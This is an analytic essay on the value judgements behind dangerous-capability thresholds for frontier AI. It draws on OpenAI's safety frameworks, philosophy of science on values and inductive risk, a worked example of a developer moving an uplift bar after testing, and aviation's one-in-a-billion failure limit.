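# Legitimate value judgements in setting dangerous-capability thresholds for frontier AI

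## What a capability threshold is and where value judgements enter it

A dangerous-capability threshold is an ability, specified by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer or a law, that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt once a model has it. The ability might be helping an amateur make a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Companies that train the most advanced models have published such thresholds since 2023 and use them to decide how closely to guard a model and whether to release it. Tests can show much of what a model can do, but they cannot settle how many deaths make a harm "severe" or what chance of that harm people should accept. These are value judgements, and so far developers have mostly made them themselves.

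### Models, safety frameworks and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models in existence. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that on this definition the frontier moves as models improve. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on the severe risks of such models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) is one example, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated.

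A dangerous-capability test, or evaluation, is a set of tasks that stand in for the steps of some harmful activity. For biology, these might include troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability by giving it tools and good instructions, which is called elicitation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to use it. It also warns that a high score on some tests does not establish that the model has reached a threshold, though a low score can help rule that out.

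### Compute, capability, risk and harm thresholds

Four kinds of threshold are in use or under discussion, and they differ in what they measure.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Anyone with the training records can check this figure, even before training is finished. But compute is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a compute limit may miss small models with harmful abilities and may leave testers with too many large, harmless ones to examine. Both the forum and Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter.

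A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Most safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds because they are relatively closely tied to the danger and developers can test for them. They still leave out much that determines whether harm occurs, including how many people want to do harm and how well society has prepared.

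A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, whatever capability causes it. For example, American aviation regulators require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen no more than once per billion flight-hours. There is almost no data on past AI accidents, so nobody can yet estimate the corresponding probabilities for AI with much confidence.

A harm threshold specifies only how severe a harm must be. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

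In principle, the kinds of threshold fit together. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first state how much risk it will accept, then map the pathways from a model's abilities to harm, and then set the capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed the stated limit. This makes the value judgement explicit from the start. A company that sets a capability threshold directly also judges how much risk to accept, but readers have to infer that judgement from the threshold.

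### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each category of danger the company tracks. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give "novices" meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than they would get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. People in the field call this extra help "uplift". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

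Seven value judgements go into this threshold: which harms count, how severe they must be, whose harm counts, what baseline to use, what probability of harm is too high, how much evidence is enough, and what happens once a model crosses the threshold.

**Which harms count.** OpenAI tracks a category of danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, the relevant capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, without frontier AI. Finally, it must be immediate or irreparable. For several of these criteria, whether a danger meets them is largely a matter of fact, but making them conditions is a choice. A harm that nobody knows how to measure gets no threshold, however bad it might be, and neither does a slow harm that society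 could still repair. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework when it adopted the criteria.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. In the document it wrote for regulators, OpenAI uses 50 deaths or $1 billion instead. No new fact about biology explains the difference. If the two halves of each definition are read as equally bad, which OpenAI does not claim, the definitions also imply different trade-offs between lives and money. The regulatory definition implies $20 million per death, while the other implies $100 million if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200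 billion.

The link between the definition of severe harm and the High threshold is also unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the published policies, gives OpenAI 20% for defining its risk tolerance, because OpenAI has not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to the definition or specified how many thousands of people that definition covers.

**Whose harm counts.** OpenAI counts people regardless of where they live, while American nuclear regulators, according to Koessler and colleagues, consider the population within 50 miles of a plant. A count of casualties also treats every death alike, whereas American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Who causes the harm matters too. OpenAI associates its High threshold with terrorism by non-state actors, so this threshold doesn't cover help to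 a government's weapons programme.

A 2021 baseline predates the public release of ChatGPT, so it compares a model with search engines and textbooks. Uplift accumulates against a fixed baseline like this one, but may vanish when the baseline moves. If each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the model before it, each step looks small, yet the fifth model is ten points above the starting position. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises this objection to most safety frameworks, arguing that comparison with earlier AI systems can gradually make intolerable risk look normal. A moving baseline also has some merit, since withholding a model prevents little if an equally capable one is already free to download. The same paper criticises developers for failing to specify whether they have a novice or an expert attacker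 in mind. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids that criticism at the High level by specifying a novice.

**How much probability.** OpenAI refers to "meaningful" assistance and a "significantly increased" likelihood and frequency of attacks, but gives no number for either. Two readers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a rise in the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 1.5% is significant.

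**How much evidence.** The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the High threshold almost word for word as its "Tier 2" and describes how OpenAI decides whether a model has reached it. As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI judged that a model named Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold and ran further evaluations. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model met the threshold, the first it had designated at that level.

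When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have security controls in place, and before release it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical threshold in biology, it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Other responses are possible, such as giving the model only to vetted laboratories. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes thresholds of this kind for governing what developers must do but settling little about who may obtain the capability.

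At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before it is released to outside customers, with the same advisory group and committee as part of the process. The wording of the thresholds may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had begun to revise the framework.

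### Inductive risk and mixed claims

Philosophers of science distinguish epistemic values from non-epistemic ones. Epistemic values, such as predictive accuracy and internal coherence, count in favour of a claim's being true. Non-epistemic values are moral, political and social, such as saving lives or keeping research open. In *An Introduction to Values and Science*, Elliott and Richards describe an influential late-twentieth-century view that they call the value-free ideal. It holds that non-epistemic values may guide what scientists study and what others do with the results, but should not affect the decision to accept a result. Some philosophers still defend a version of this ideal, and others doubt that anyone can sharply separate the two kinds of value.

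The best-known argument against the ideal concerns inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want more assurance that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas revived the argument from 2000 onwards. Elliott and Richards explain her view with an example in which scientists study a chemical that may be deadly. If the scientists wrongly call it deadly, industry bears the cost of needless regulation, but if they wrongly call it harmless, people die. The scientists cannot determine from the data how to weigh these two errors.

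A tester of AI models is in much the same position. Wrongly reporting that a model cannot help a novice may lead to deaths, and wrongly reporting that it can may keep a useful tool from medical researchers. The tester can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by reporting a probability instead of a verdict and leaving the decision to somebody else. Elliott and Richards observe that a scientist who reports only a range of outcomes still has to choose which range to describe and when to withhold judgement. In a biological test, someone has to decide how many hours to spend on elicitation, which novices to recruit and how to score a half-finished protocol before there is any probability to report. Each choice shifts the balance between missed dangers and false alarms.

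Value judgements also enter through the definitions of terms, and unlike inductive risk, this role for values does not shrink as evidence improves. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential or political value judgement. *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript by Dung that has not yet been peer reviewed, applies this idea to research on making AI systems behave as intended, where "safety" and "harmlessness" are terms of this kind. "This model does not significantly increase the risk of severe harm" is also a mixed claim. Even if a tester knew everything the model would ever cause, whether the claim is true would still depend on what counts as "severe" and "significant".

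One defence is to make the claim conditional, as in "if severe harm means thousands of deaths, then this model does not significantly increase the risk of it". Anyone who defines severe harm differently can then set the result aside. Dung grants that science could perhaps proceed this way but finds that alignment researchers do not. None of the abstracts he examined marks an assumption as ethical or normative. OpenAI partly follows this approach. It defines severe harm in a footnote but gives no such definition of "meaningful" assistance, on which its High threshold depends.

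### How much evidence is enough

The dependence of evidence on costs can be made exact with a little arithmetic. Let p be the probability, on present evidence, that a model is dangerous. The developer either imposes safeguards or does not. Suppose that a missed danger (no safeguards, dangerous model) costs M, that a false alarm (safeguards, harmless model) costs A, and that a correct decision costs nothing. Without safeguards the expected cost is p × M. With them it is (1 − p) × A. Safeguards are therefore the cheaper choice when

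pM > (1 − p)A, which rearranges to p > A/(A + M).

The right-hand side is the evidence bar, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The table gives the bar for three weightings and applies each to a model with a 5% probability of being dangerous.

| Cost of a missed danger | Evidence bar | Expected cost without safeguards at 5% | Expected cost with safeguards at 5% | Safeguards warranted at 5%? |
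|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 99A | 1% | 4.95A | 0.95A | Yes |
| M = 9A | 10% | 0.45A | 0.95A | No |
| M = A | 50% | 0.05A | 0.95A | No |

Three people can thus agree on the test results and on the 5% probability but disagree about whether to act, without any of them making an error of fact or logic. The formula can also be used to infer a developer's weighting from the probability at which it acts. A developer who waits until danger is more likely than not is behaving as if a missed catastrophe were no worse than a false alarm. OpenAI's practice of acting when it cannot rule a danger out implies that it gives a missed catastrophe far more weight, though how much more is unclear because the company doesn't put a number on "rule out". If it meant pushing the probability below 1%, M would have to be at least 99 times A. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for more consequential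 and irreversible harms, which amounts to acting at a lower probability as M grows.

The formula leaves out some things that matter in practice. One is that people dispute the costs. Part of A is easy to quantify. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Another part is diffuse. OpenAI points out in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that the abilities that could help someone recreate a biological threat also drive scientific progress, so a refusal that stops a terrorist may also stop a vaccine researcher. Estimating M requires a value for human life and perhaps for future generations. The two costs also fall on different people. Suppose that M is 99A but outsiders would bear nine tenths of it. A developer that counted only its own losses would use M = 9.9A, which would raise its bar from 1% to about 9%. It would then release the model with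 a 5% probability of danger and apply no safeguards.

The probability is uncertain as well. Suppose one expert puts it at 2%, another puts it at 20%, and the bar is 10%. The ordinary average is 11%, which is above the bar, but the geometric average, also a respectable way to combine estimates, is about 6%, which is below it. A developer who would rather release the model has an incentive to use the geometric average or to rely on the expert who gave the lower estimate.

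Finally, developers usually have more options than full safeguards or none. They can monitor users, restrict access, delay release, or run more tests, as OpenAI did with Astra. Each option requires a different level of evidence. If a safeguard imposes a burden C whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevents a share e of the harm M, it is worth having when the probability p that the model is dangerous exceeds C/(eM). If M is 100 times C, a perfect safeguard is worth having above 1%, and one that prevents half the harm is worth having only above 2%. A probability too low to justify withholding a model may therefore be high enough to justify monitoring how people use it.

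All of this reasoning relies on adding up expected losses, which is itself an ethical position. Someone who thinks people have a right not to bear a danger they never agreed to would object to this method whatever the numbers were.

### Two senses of "legitimate"

A value judgement can be legitimate in two senses. The first is that it is compatible with sound inquiry, meaning that it does not distort the evidence to favour a conclusion someone wanted in advance. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this. The second is that whoever makes the judgement is entitled to make it for others, as a parliament is.

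Sound inquiry and legitimate authority can each exist without the other. A developer might announce before testing that it regards a missed danger as 99 times worse than a false alarm, run honest tests and publish everything. Its inquiry would be sound, but the people exposed to the remaining risk would have had no say in that ratio. Conversely, an elected legislature might be entitled to set the harm threshold at 50 deaths, but then spoil the inquiry by instructing its testing agency to find that no domestic model exceeds it.

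Koessler and colleagues hold that regulators generally have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to define risk thresholds, because the harms fall largely on people outside the company. But they think companies should define the thresholds if regulators do not. Developers partly agree. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations for the whole industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company thinks society should decide where those limits lie, but leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what role governments would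 play.

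## How philosophers separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of values

Even if a finding such as "this model gives novices no significant help" has to involve value judgements, some of them may be unacceptable. A tester who demands strong evidence of safety because lives are at stake seems to reason well, while one who calls a model safe because the company needs the revenue does not. In *The new demarcation problem*, Holman and Wilholt (2022) named the problem of how to draw this distinction. The old demarcation problem, Karl Popper's, was how to tell science from pseudoscience. In *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem*, Resnik and Elliott (2023) consider the new one harder, because a study can qualify as science and still have gone wrong in many ways under the influence of money or politics.

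### A bar raised after the test

To compare the answers, suppose a developer announces in January that a model gives novices "significant help" if it raises their success rate in a laboratory exercise by at least ten percentage points over what they achieve with a search engine. The developer also promises safeguards whenever there is more than a 25% chance that a model's true uplift is at least ten points. By the cost formula, the 25% threshold treats a missed danger as three times as bad as a false alarm.

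In June it tests a new model on 200 novices. Twenty of the 100 who have only a search engine complete the exercise, compared with 29 of the 100 who also have the model. The measured uplift is nine points, just short of the ten-point bar, but luck can shift the result a good deal in groups this small. The standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.29 × 0.71/100), or about six points. If the developer starts with no view about the size of the uplift and the errors follow a normal curve, there is about a 43% chance that the true uplift is ten points or more, so the model needs safeguards.

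The developer then raises the uplift bar to fifteen points. The chance that the true uplift is that large is only about 16%, so the developer sells the model without safeguards. In a document published with the model, the developer gives two reasons for the change. The first is that the exercise leaves out the difficulty of obtaining materials and so overstates the help a real attacker would get. The second is that the safeguards would hinder biologists' legitimate work. The first reason is a factual claim and the second is a value judgement. The developer does not mention in the document that it also earns more by releasing early.

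### Keeping values out

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the ideal that experts should keep their values out of their findings altogether. If they could, nobody would need to separate acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. Schroeder, in *Thinking about Values in Science*, quotes Betz's argument that this value-free ideal leaves a democracy's collective goals to legitimate institutions instead of a handful of experts. An expert who decides which risks are worth taking, and hides that decision in a technical finding, takes it away from everyone else. Betz thinks experts should assert without qualification only what is beyond reasonable doubt. For everything else, they should state how uncertain they are and what follows from each assumption, and leave the choice to whoever has the authority to make it.

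In the example, the testers would report the two success rates, along with the 43% chance of an uplift of at least ten points and the 16% chance of at least fifteen. They would not use the word "significant". Raising the bar would then not change their report.

However, value choices arise throughout the work, from recruiting the novices to scoring their attempts. In *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, Elliott draws on Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown, who think scientists cannot realistically pass all of these choices to others. Ten such choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions of the result, far more than any official could use. Betz also allows heavier hedging, but a claim like "this model might possibly help some novices" is unlikely to be wrong mainly because it is so vague. Elliott observes that deciding how far to hedge is itself a value judgement, because every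 hedge removes some information that policymakers could use.

Betz presents his view as an ideal that scientists can approach without reaching. They can come quite close in the last step of the reasoning, where the developer made its change. If the testers routinely reported the chance of exceeding five, ten and fifteen points, outsiders could see what the model would need under each threshold, and the developer would gain less by moving the threshold. But leaving the choice to the company's managers would not meet Betz's democratic concern, because they are also unelected.

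### Values and the amount of evidence

Heather Douglas accepts that values belong in scientific reasoning but limits how they may be used. On her account, values play a direct role when they are treated as reasons to accept a claim, as evidence is, and an indirect role when they help determine how much evidence is enough. She permits only the indirect role when scientists assess a hypothesis. A tester who fears many deaths may therefore demand more evidence that a model is harmless, but may not treat that fear as a reason to believe the model is harmful.

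Her argument for the indirect role is that scientists have the same duty as anyone else not to be reckless or negligent, so they must consider the consequences of being wrong. The ban on the direct role guards against wishful thinking. If wanting a conclusion counted in its favour, a strong enough wish could outweigh any amount of evidence.

The developer's 25% evidence bar is a plain case of the indirect role, but the developer kept that bar and changed the meaning of "significant". Concern for biologists can properly influence that definition, because it sets how much extra help to an attacker is worth guarding against. The developer's factual reason, that would-be attackers usually fail because they lack materials, is more doubtful. Data showing this would count as evidence. But if the developer came to believe it because the belief allowed a sale, it used its wish to sell in place of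 evidence, and the change breaks Douglas's rule. The published document would read the same either way, so an outsider would have to ask for the data.

Resnik and Elliott object that values can corrupt research without serving as evidence. Companies have adjusted experimental designs and statistical models to suit their financial interests and have suppressed unwelcome results. A company scientist can avoid finding a chemical's hormonal effects by not measuring them, without treating profit as evidence that the chemical is safe. The rule against using values as evidence may also be too strict in some cases. Where several climate models fit the data equally well, climatologists might reasonably choose among them with public health in mind.

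Daniel Steel's rival rule allows the climate case. It lets non-epistemic values decide between options only when the evidence and the epistemic values leave them tied. But his rule does little about the case of the unmeasured hormone, because a choice of what to measure may never openly conflict with an epistemic value. Douglas has since suggested that managing values may require a more varied approach. Her rule is more convincing as one requirement among several than as a complete test. It forbids a developer to reason from "we want to sell this model" to "this model is harmless", but a developer can obey it and still run a poor trial.

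### Disclosing the values

Some philosophers would let experts make value judgements as long as they are open about them. Douglas (2023), in *The importance of values for science*, argues that scientists' values are a key basis for public trust in them, along with their expertise and their participation in a well-functioning expert community. Kevin Elliott has long argued for value transparency on more practical grounds. People who know which values shaped a result can tell whether relying on it might promote something they oppose. They may also be able to rework the result to fit their own priorities, or try to influence the value judgement if they learn of it early enough.

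Publication alone does not achieve this. The information has to reach the right audience (openness), that audience has to be able to understand and use it (comprehensibility), and the people who communicate it have to be aware of the values and able to put them into words (explicitness). The developer's document does fairly well on openness but worse on comprehensibility, because few readers know what five more points in a laboratory exercise would mean for the chance of an attack. Explicitness is the hardest to achieve here. The document omits the company's earnings, and the staff who wrote it may not know how much the hope of an early release influenced them.

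Even an honest account of motives may leave out what people most want to know, which is how the decision is likely to affect things they care about. The designers of an American system for selecting patients for extra care used past health spending as a measure of need. Black patients tended to have less money to spend on care than other equally ill patients, so the system put them at a disadvantage. A frank statement of the designers' aims would not have revealed this. Machine-learning systems also find solutions their makers did not foresee. One system for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant ones were more likely to appear in photographs next to a ruler. Statements of value need to be accompanied by tests of the results, because people cannot disclose effects they have not noticed.

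Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that demanding openness can itself do harm. He starts from Onora O'Neill's argument that experts will invent reasons for the public when outsiders can't understand their real ones. He then argues that the pressure to be open can also change what experts do, because they come to act only in ways they can justify to non-experts. For example, Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, relied for years on the share of donations that a charity spent on running costs. Donors understood this figure easily, but charities competed for better ratings by cutting staff and administration until they did their work less well.

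A percentage-point bar carries the same danger. A virologist might think that help with one difficult step matters more than the overall success rate, but struggle to explain this to the public. A developer that fears having to defend her judgement may keep using the overall success rate even though its own expert thinks it a poor measure. The philosopher Stephen John goes further and argues against any presumption of openness in science communication, partly because people who expect science to be free of values may reject sound results when they learn otherwise. Moore (2018) finds John's case disquietingly persuasive at first glance, but compares it to the way doctors treated patients in the 1950s.

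Nguyen grants that close scrutiny can be right when the stakes and the risk of corruption are high. A developer judging whether its own products could kill thousands of people meets both conditions. He also distinguishes openness towards the public from openness towards other experts, and considers the second less intrusive. The developer could give its full reasoning and data to independent biologists and a shorter account to everyone else. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the public would then have to trust the biologists.

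Transparency also sets a low standard for values. A developer could meet it fully by writing "we raised the bar to reach the market before a rival", and this disclosure would not make anyone who objected safer.

### Democratic endorsement

Schroeder argues in *Democratic Values* that when scientists must appeal to values, they should appeal to those of the public or its representatives. He rejects both transparency as a foundation for public trust in science and the proposal that each member of the public should trust scientists who share her values.

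This rests on a distinction between ethics and political philosophy. An ethical standard concerns which values are right, while a political standard concerns who may decide for people who disagree, and so involves representation, authority and accountability. In Schroeder's example, a government official has good ethical reasons to recommend one religion over another. A private citizen could act on those reasons, but the official may not do so in public. Douglas's appeal to recklessness is ethical, since it directs scientists to weigh the consequences of error for themselves. But in 2005 she made a political argument, writing that ideally a public debate would settle contested values and scientists would then use the outcome in their work.

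The distinction matters for the raised bar because fifteen points could be the right figure, all things considered, and the developer could still lack the authority to impose it. The same is true of ten points. The developer chose both figures alone, so neither has democratic endorsement. Under this test, it doesn't matter that the developer raised the bar after the result.

Consulting the people with an interest in the outcome would not be enough either. As Schroeder notes, international pesticide manufacturers have a stake in American environmental policy, but that does not mean they deserve a vote on it. A developer that asked its customers and a few security specialists about the new threshold might learn something useful without gaining any authority from the public. In *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*, de Melo-Martín (2024) lists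 citizen panels, community advisory boards and deliberative polls among the proposed procedures. She calls most such proposals underdeveloped, and their supporters admit that it is hard to say which population counts and how to reach agreement within it.

The view also faces moral objections. Schroeder (2016), in *Using Democratic Values in Science*, concedes that it places a significant burden on scientists who disagree with the public. A tester who thought a fifteen-point threshold reckless would still have to classify models by it. Worse, the public may hold morally unacceptable values. A citizen panel might, for example, approve the higher threshold because the likely victims belonged to a minority it disliked.

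In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder considers whether scientists may veto such values and thinks that they should sometimes ignore the public, because some values conflict with whatever gives democratic decisions their authority. For example, a panel that denies some citizens equal standing cannot easily defend its verdict by appealing to the equal standing of citizens. He has also proposed "filtering" the public's values to remove objectionable ones and "laundering" those that rest on false beliefs. If people wanted a high threshold only because they falsely believed that nobody could make a pathogen outside a state laboratory, the tester could work out what they would want if they knew the truth.

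Mapping Ignorance's *Too much democracy in democratic science?* questions whether scientists should decide which public values to set aside. It objects that the public has often judged such matters better than scientists have, and suggests that political or legal experts could supervise instead. The objection is stronger when the decision belongs to a developer, because a company that could set aside public values it found objectionable would regain much of the power that democratic endorsement was supposed to take from it. It would be safer to give the veto to a court or an independent regulator.

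Putting every choice in a trial to a vote would also be impractical, but democratic legitimacy may not require it. Civil servants make many value judgements that voters have never considered, and people often accept them because the officials work under a public mandate and are accountable for what they do. A government testing agency could claim similar discretion, but the developer in the example has no such mandate.

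### Shared conventions and norms

Other answers concern the rules of inquiry. Torsten Wilholt argues that a research community needs common conventions about how to balance the risks of error, because its members can't examine every choice behind each other's results. A researcher who departs from these conventions without saying so misleads everyone who relies on the result.

De Melo-Martín retells his main example, bisphenol A, a chemical that mimics the hormone oestrogen. Some industry studies of low doses used a strain of rat that barely responds to any oestrogen. In several of these studies, the investigators gave other rats of that strain a drug well known to act like the hormone, and these showed no effect either. The investigators should have concluded that the strain was unsuitable. Instead they left this comparison out of their publications, which led readers to think bisphenol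 A was less risky than the evidence warranted.

AI developers have no common figure for significant uplift, so in the example the January announcement has to serve as the convention. Readers who relied on it had a definite idea of how often the policy would fail. With groups of this size, a model whose true uplift was thirteen points would go without safeguards about one time in eight. But if the developer raises the bar to fifteen whenever a result would otherwise trigger safeguards, such a model goes without them more than one time in three, because the bar was in effect fifteen from the start. Announcing the change in June informs people about this model, but too late for anyone who trusted the policy in the spring, and it gives them little reason to trust the new bar.

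One weakness of conventions is that they contain value judgements too. Wilholt himself describes them as a community's implicit consensus about how valuable correct results are and how grave mistakes would be. An industry could therefore settle on a lenient convention. Resnik and Elliott add that a fixed standard is unlikely to serve every audience, while standards that vary with the audience create confusion. The usual reply is that people can challenge a convention, provided they say openly where they depart from it. This works best when someone outside the industry can make the challenge.

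Resnik and Elliott give up the search for a single criterion and instead propose eighteen norms, including honesty, rigour, control of bias, openness and social responsibility. They base these norms on the aim of producing reliable knowledge, the conditions researchers need to work together, and accountability to the public. They admit that the norms are platitudes unless concrete rules support them, such as the rule that researchers register clinical trials in a public database. A similar rule for a developer would be to register its threshold with an outside party before testing begins.

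Their verdicts come in degrees. The developer's trial would rate quite well because it had a comparison group and the company reported the numbers honestly. The classification would rate badly because the company had a financial interest in it and chose the threshold after seeing the result. A regulator could accept the nine-point finding and reject the conclusion the developer drew from it.

With eighteen norms and no fixed weights, a lenient judge might be able to excuse almost anything. Resnik and Elliott accept that the norms can conflict and that applying them takes judgement. They argue that research varies too much for any simple criterion, and that a court or drug regulator usually needs to know whether a study is good enough for the purpose at hand. This is fair, but it makes the choice of judge important, and a developer should not assess itself.

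### Which worries call for a line

Each test so far has assumed a different account of what goes wrong when values influence science. De Melo-Martín argues that only two of the usual worries justify separating legitimate from illegitimate influences. One is epistemic distortion, as in the bisphenol studies. The other is value imposition, in which scientists' own values shape policies and personal decisions for people who may not share them. This is a worry because scientists have no special expertise in ethics or politics and do not represent the range of values in society, and reasonable people disagree about such questions.

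De Melo-Martín denies that public trust is a further ground for separating acceptable from unacceptable uses of values. W. E. B. Du Bois feared that people would stop trusting scientists who had aims other than truth, and Holman and Wilholt include the authority of science among the things a solution must protect. But people can misplace both trust and distrust, so what matters is whether trust is warranted. According to de Melo-Martín, the use of values gives people good reason to withdraw trust only when it distorts the research or disregards the interests of those concerned. On this view, neither public outcry nor public indifference would show whether the developer acted legitimately in raising the bar.

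De Melo-Martín treats objectionable values in much the same way. Racist and sexist values often bias research, and fair procedures for choosing values would exclude them, so the two accepted worries already cover them. Most other cases are conflicts between values that people can reasonably hold. In 2001, for example, the US Fish and Wildlife Service called for an end to irrigation from Upper Klamath Lake to protect two endangered species of fish. The National Research Council found no sound scientific basis for the recommended water levels, and this finding gave a justification for continuing to supply the farmers. If both assessments were sound and both sets of values came from legitimate procedures, de Melo-Martín sees no illegitimate influence. People still have to weigh protecting the fish against supplying the farms, and it helps if the assessors say openly which they put first.

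Fair procedures may not always exclude objectionable values. She answers that people can agree democratically, in advance, on limits to which values may be chosen. But a majority might refuse to adopt those limits, so the same problem could recur. In the example, the company's wish for revenue would not be enough, on her view, to condemn the new bar, because she does not regard commercial values as plainly unethical. A critic would have to show that the wish distorted the finding, or that the company had no right to decide the matter for others.

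### Why the verdicts differ

Small changes to the example separate the tests from one another. In each row of the table the bar ends up at fifteen points.

| How the bar comes to be fifteen points | Values do not replace evidence | Values disclosed | Public endorsement | Bar fixed before the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trials show that the exercise overstates real help, and the developer quietly raises the bar | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
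| The developer has no new evidence, but declares smaller gains harmless and admits that it wants to beat a rival to market | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| In January the developer publishes a rule, with its reasons, that fifteen will apply if outside experts find that the exercise overstates help, and they do | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Before any tests, the industry agrees on fifteen because its members would like to believe smaller gains harmless, and keeps quiet about why | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
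| After the result, a legislature votes for fifteen and says openly that better medicine is worth the added risk | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The verdicts differ because a decision's reason, disclosure, author and timing can each change independently. Decision-makers can keep an honest reason secret or publish a bad one. If the legislature had voted for fifteen because its members wished smaller gains to be harmless, the threshold would have had public backing but no basis in evidence.

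Some failures also matter more than others. In the last row the legislature, like the developer, moves the bar after seeing the result, but it accepts a known risk on behalf of people who can vote it out, and doesn't claim that the model is less dangerous than people thought. When a developer makes the same change and reports that its model gives "no significant help", readers are likely to mistake the new definition for a reassuring finding about the model. Wagner (2022), in *No One Solution to the "New Demarcation Problem"?*, recommends judging illegitimate values from the standpoint of the particular audience and policy context. For the raised bar, that means asking who will rely on the word "significant" and how they will interpret it.

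## Numerical risk limits in aviation, nuclear power and proposals for AI

A developer that promises safeguards against "significant" help can later redefine the word. One remedy is to replace it with a numerical limit and publish the reasoning behind that limit before any testing. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used such limits for decades, and several researchers want similar limits for AI.

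### One in a billion flight hours

The American rule on aircraft systems, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires that any failure condition that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is a dangerous state caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all power to the flight controls. The rule gives no number, but aviation authorities interpret "extremely improbable" in their guidance as a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

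The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) turned to formal analysis because engineers could no longer rely on experience alone. As its *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) explains, aircraft systems had become so complex that tests and historical data did not always support a responsible judgement about failures, even as more depended on getting that judgement right.

The argument for the figure itself is short. In *AMJ 25.1309*, a European advisory text, regulators start from the accident record. About 10% of serious accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or roughly one per ten million flight hours. They write that it "seems reasonable" not to allow new designs a worse rate. But nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets this target without analysing all its systems together, so they assume, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions of this kind. SASSOFIA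 (2024), a training company that reproduces the European guidance, gives the last step, which divides the target equally among them:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure condition.

The main value judgement is that the past rate is good enough for the future. Someone could have asked for half that rate, or pointed out that a constant rate per hour means more crashes as traffic grows. At one accident per ten million hours, 20 million hours of flying a year would bring two accidents and 60 million would bring six. The figure of 100 failure conditions is a factual guess, but it matters just as much. An aircraft with 1,000 of them, each exactly at the limit, would exceed the overall target tenfold.

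Aviation regulators supplement numerical risk limits with design requirements, which protect passengers if somebody has miscalculated a probability. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a single failure should not prevent a safe landing, and designers usually need to combine at least two safety principles.

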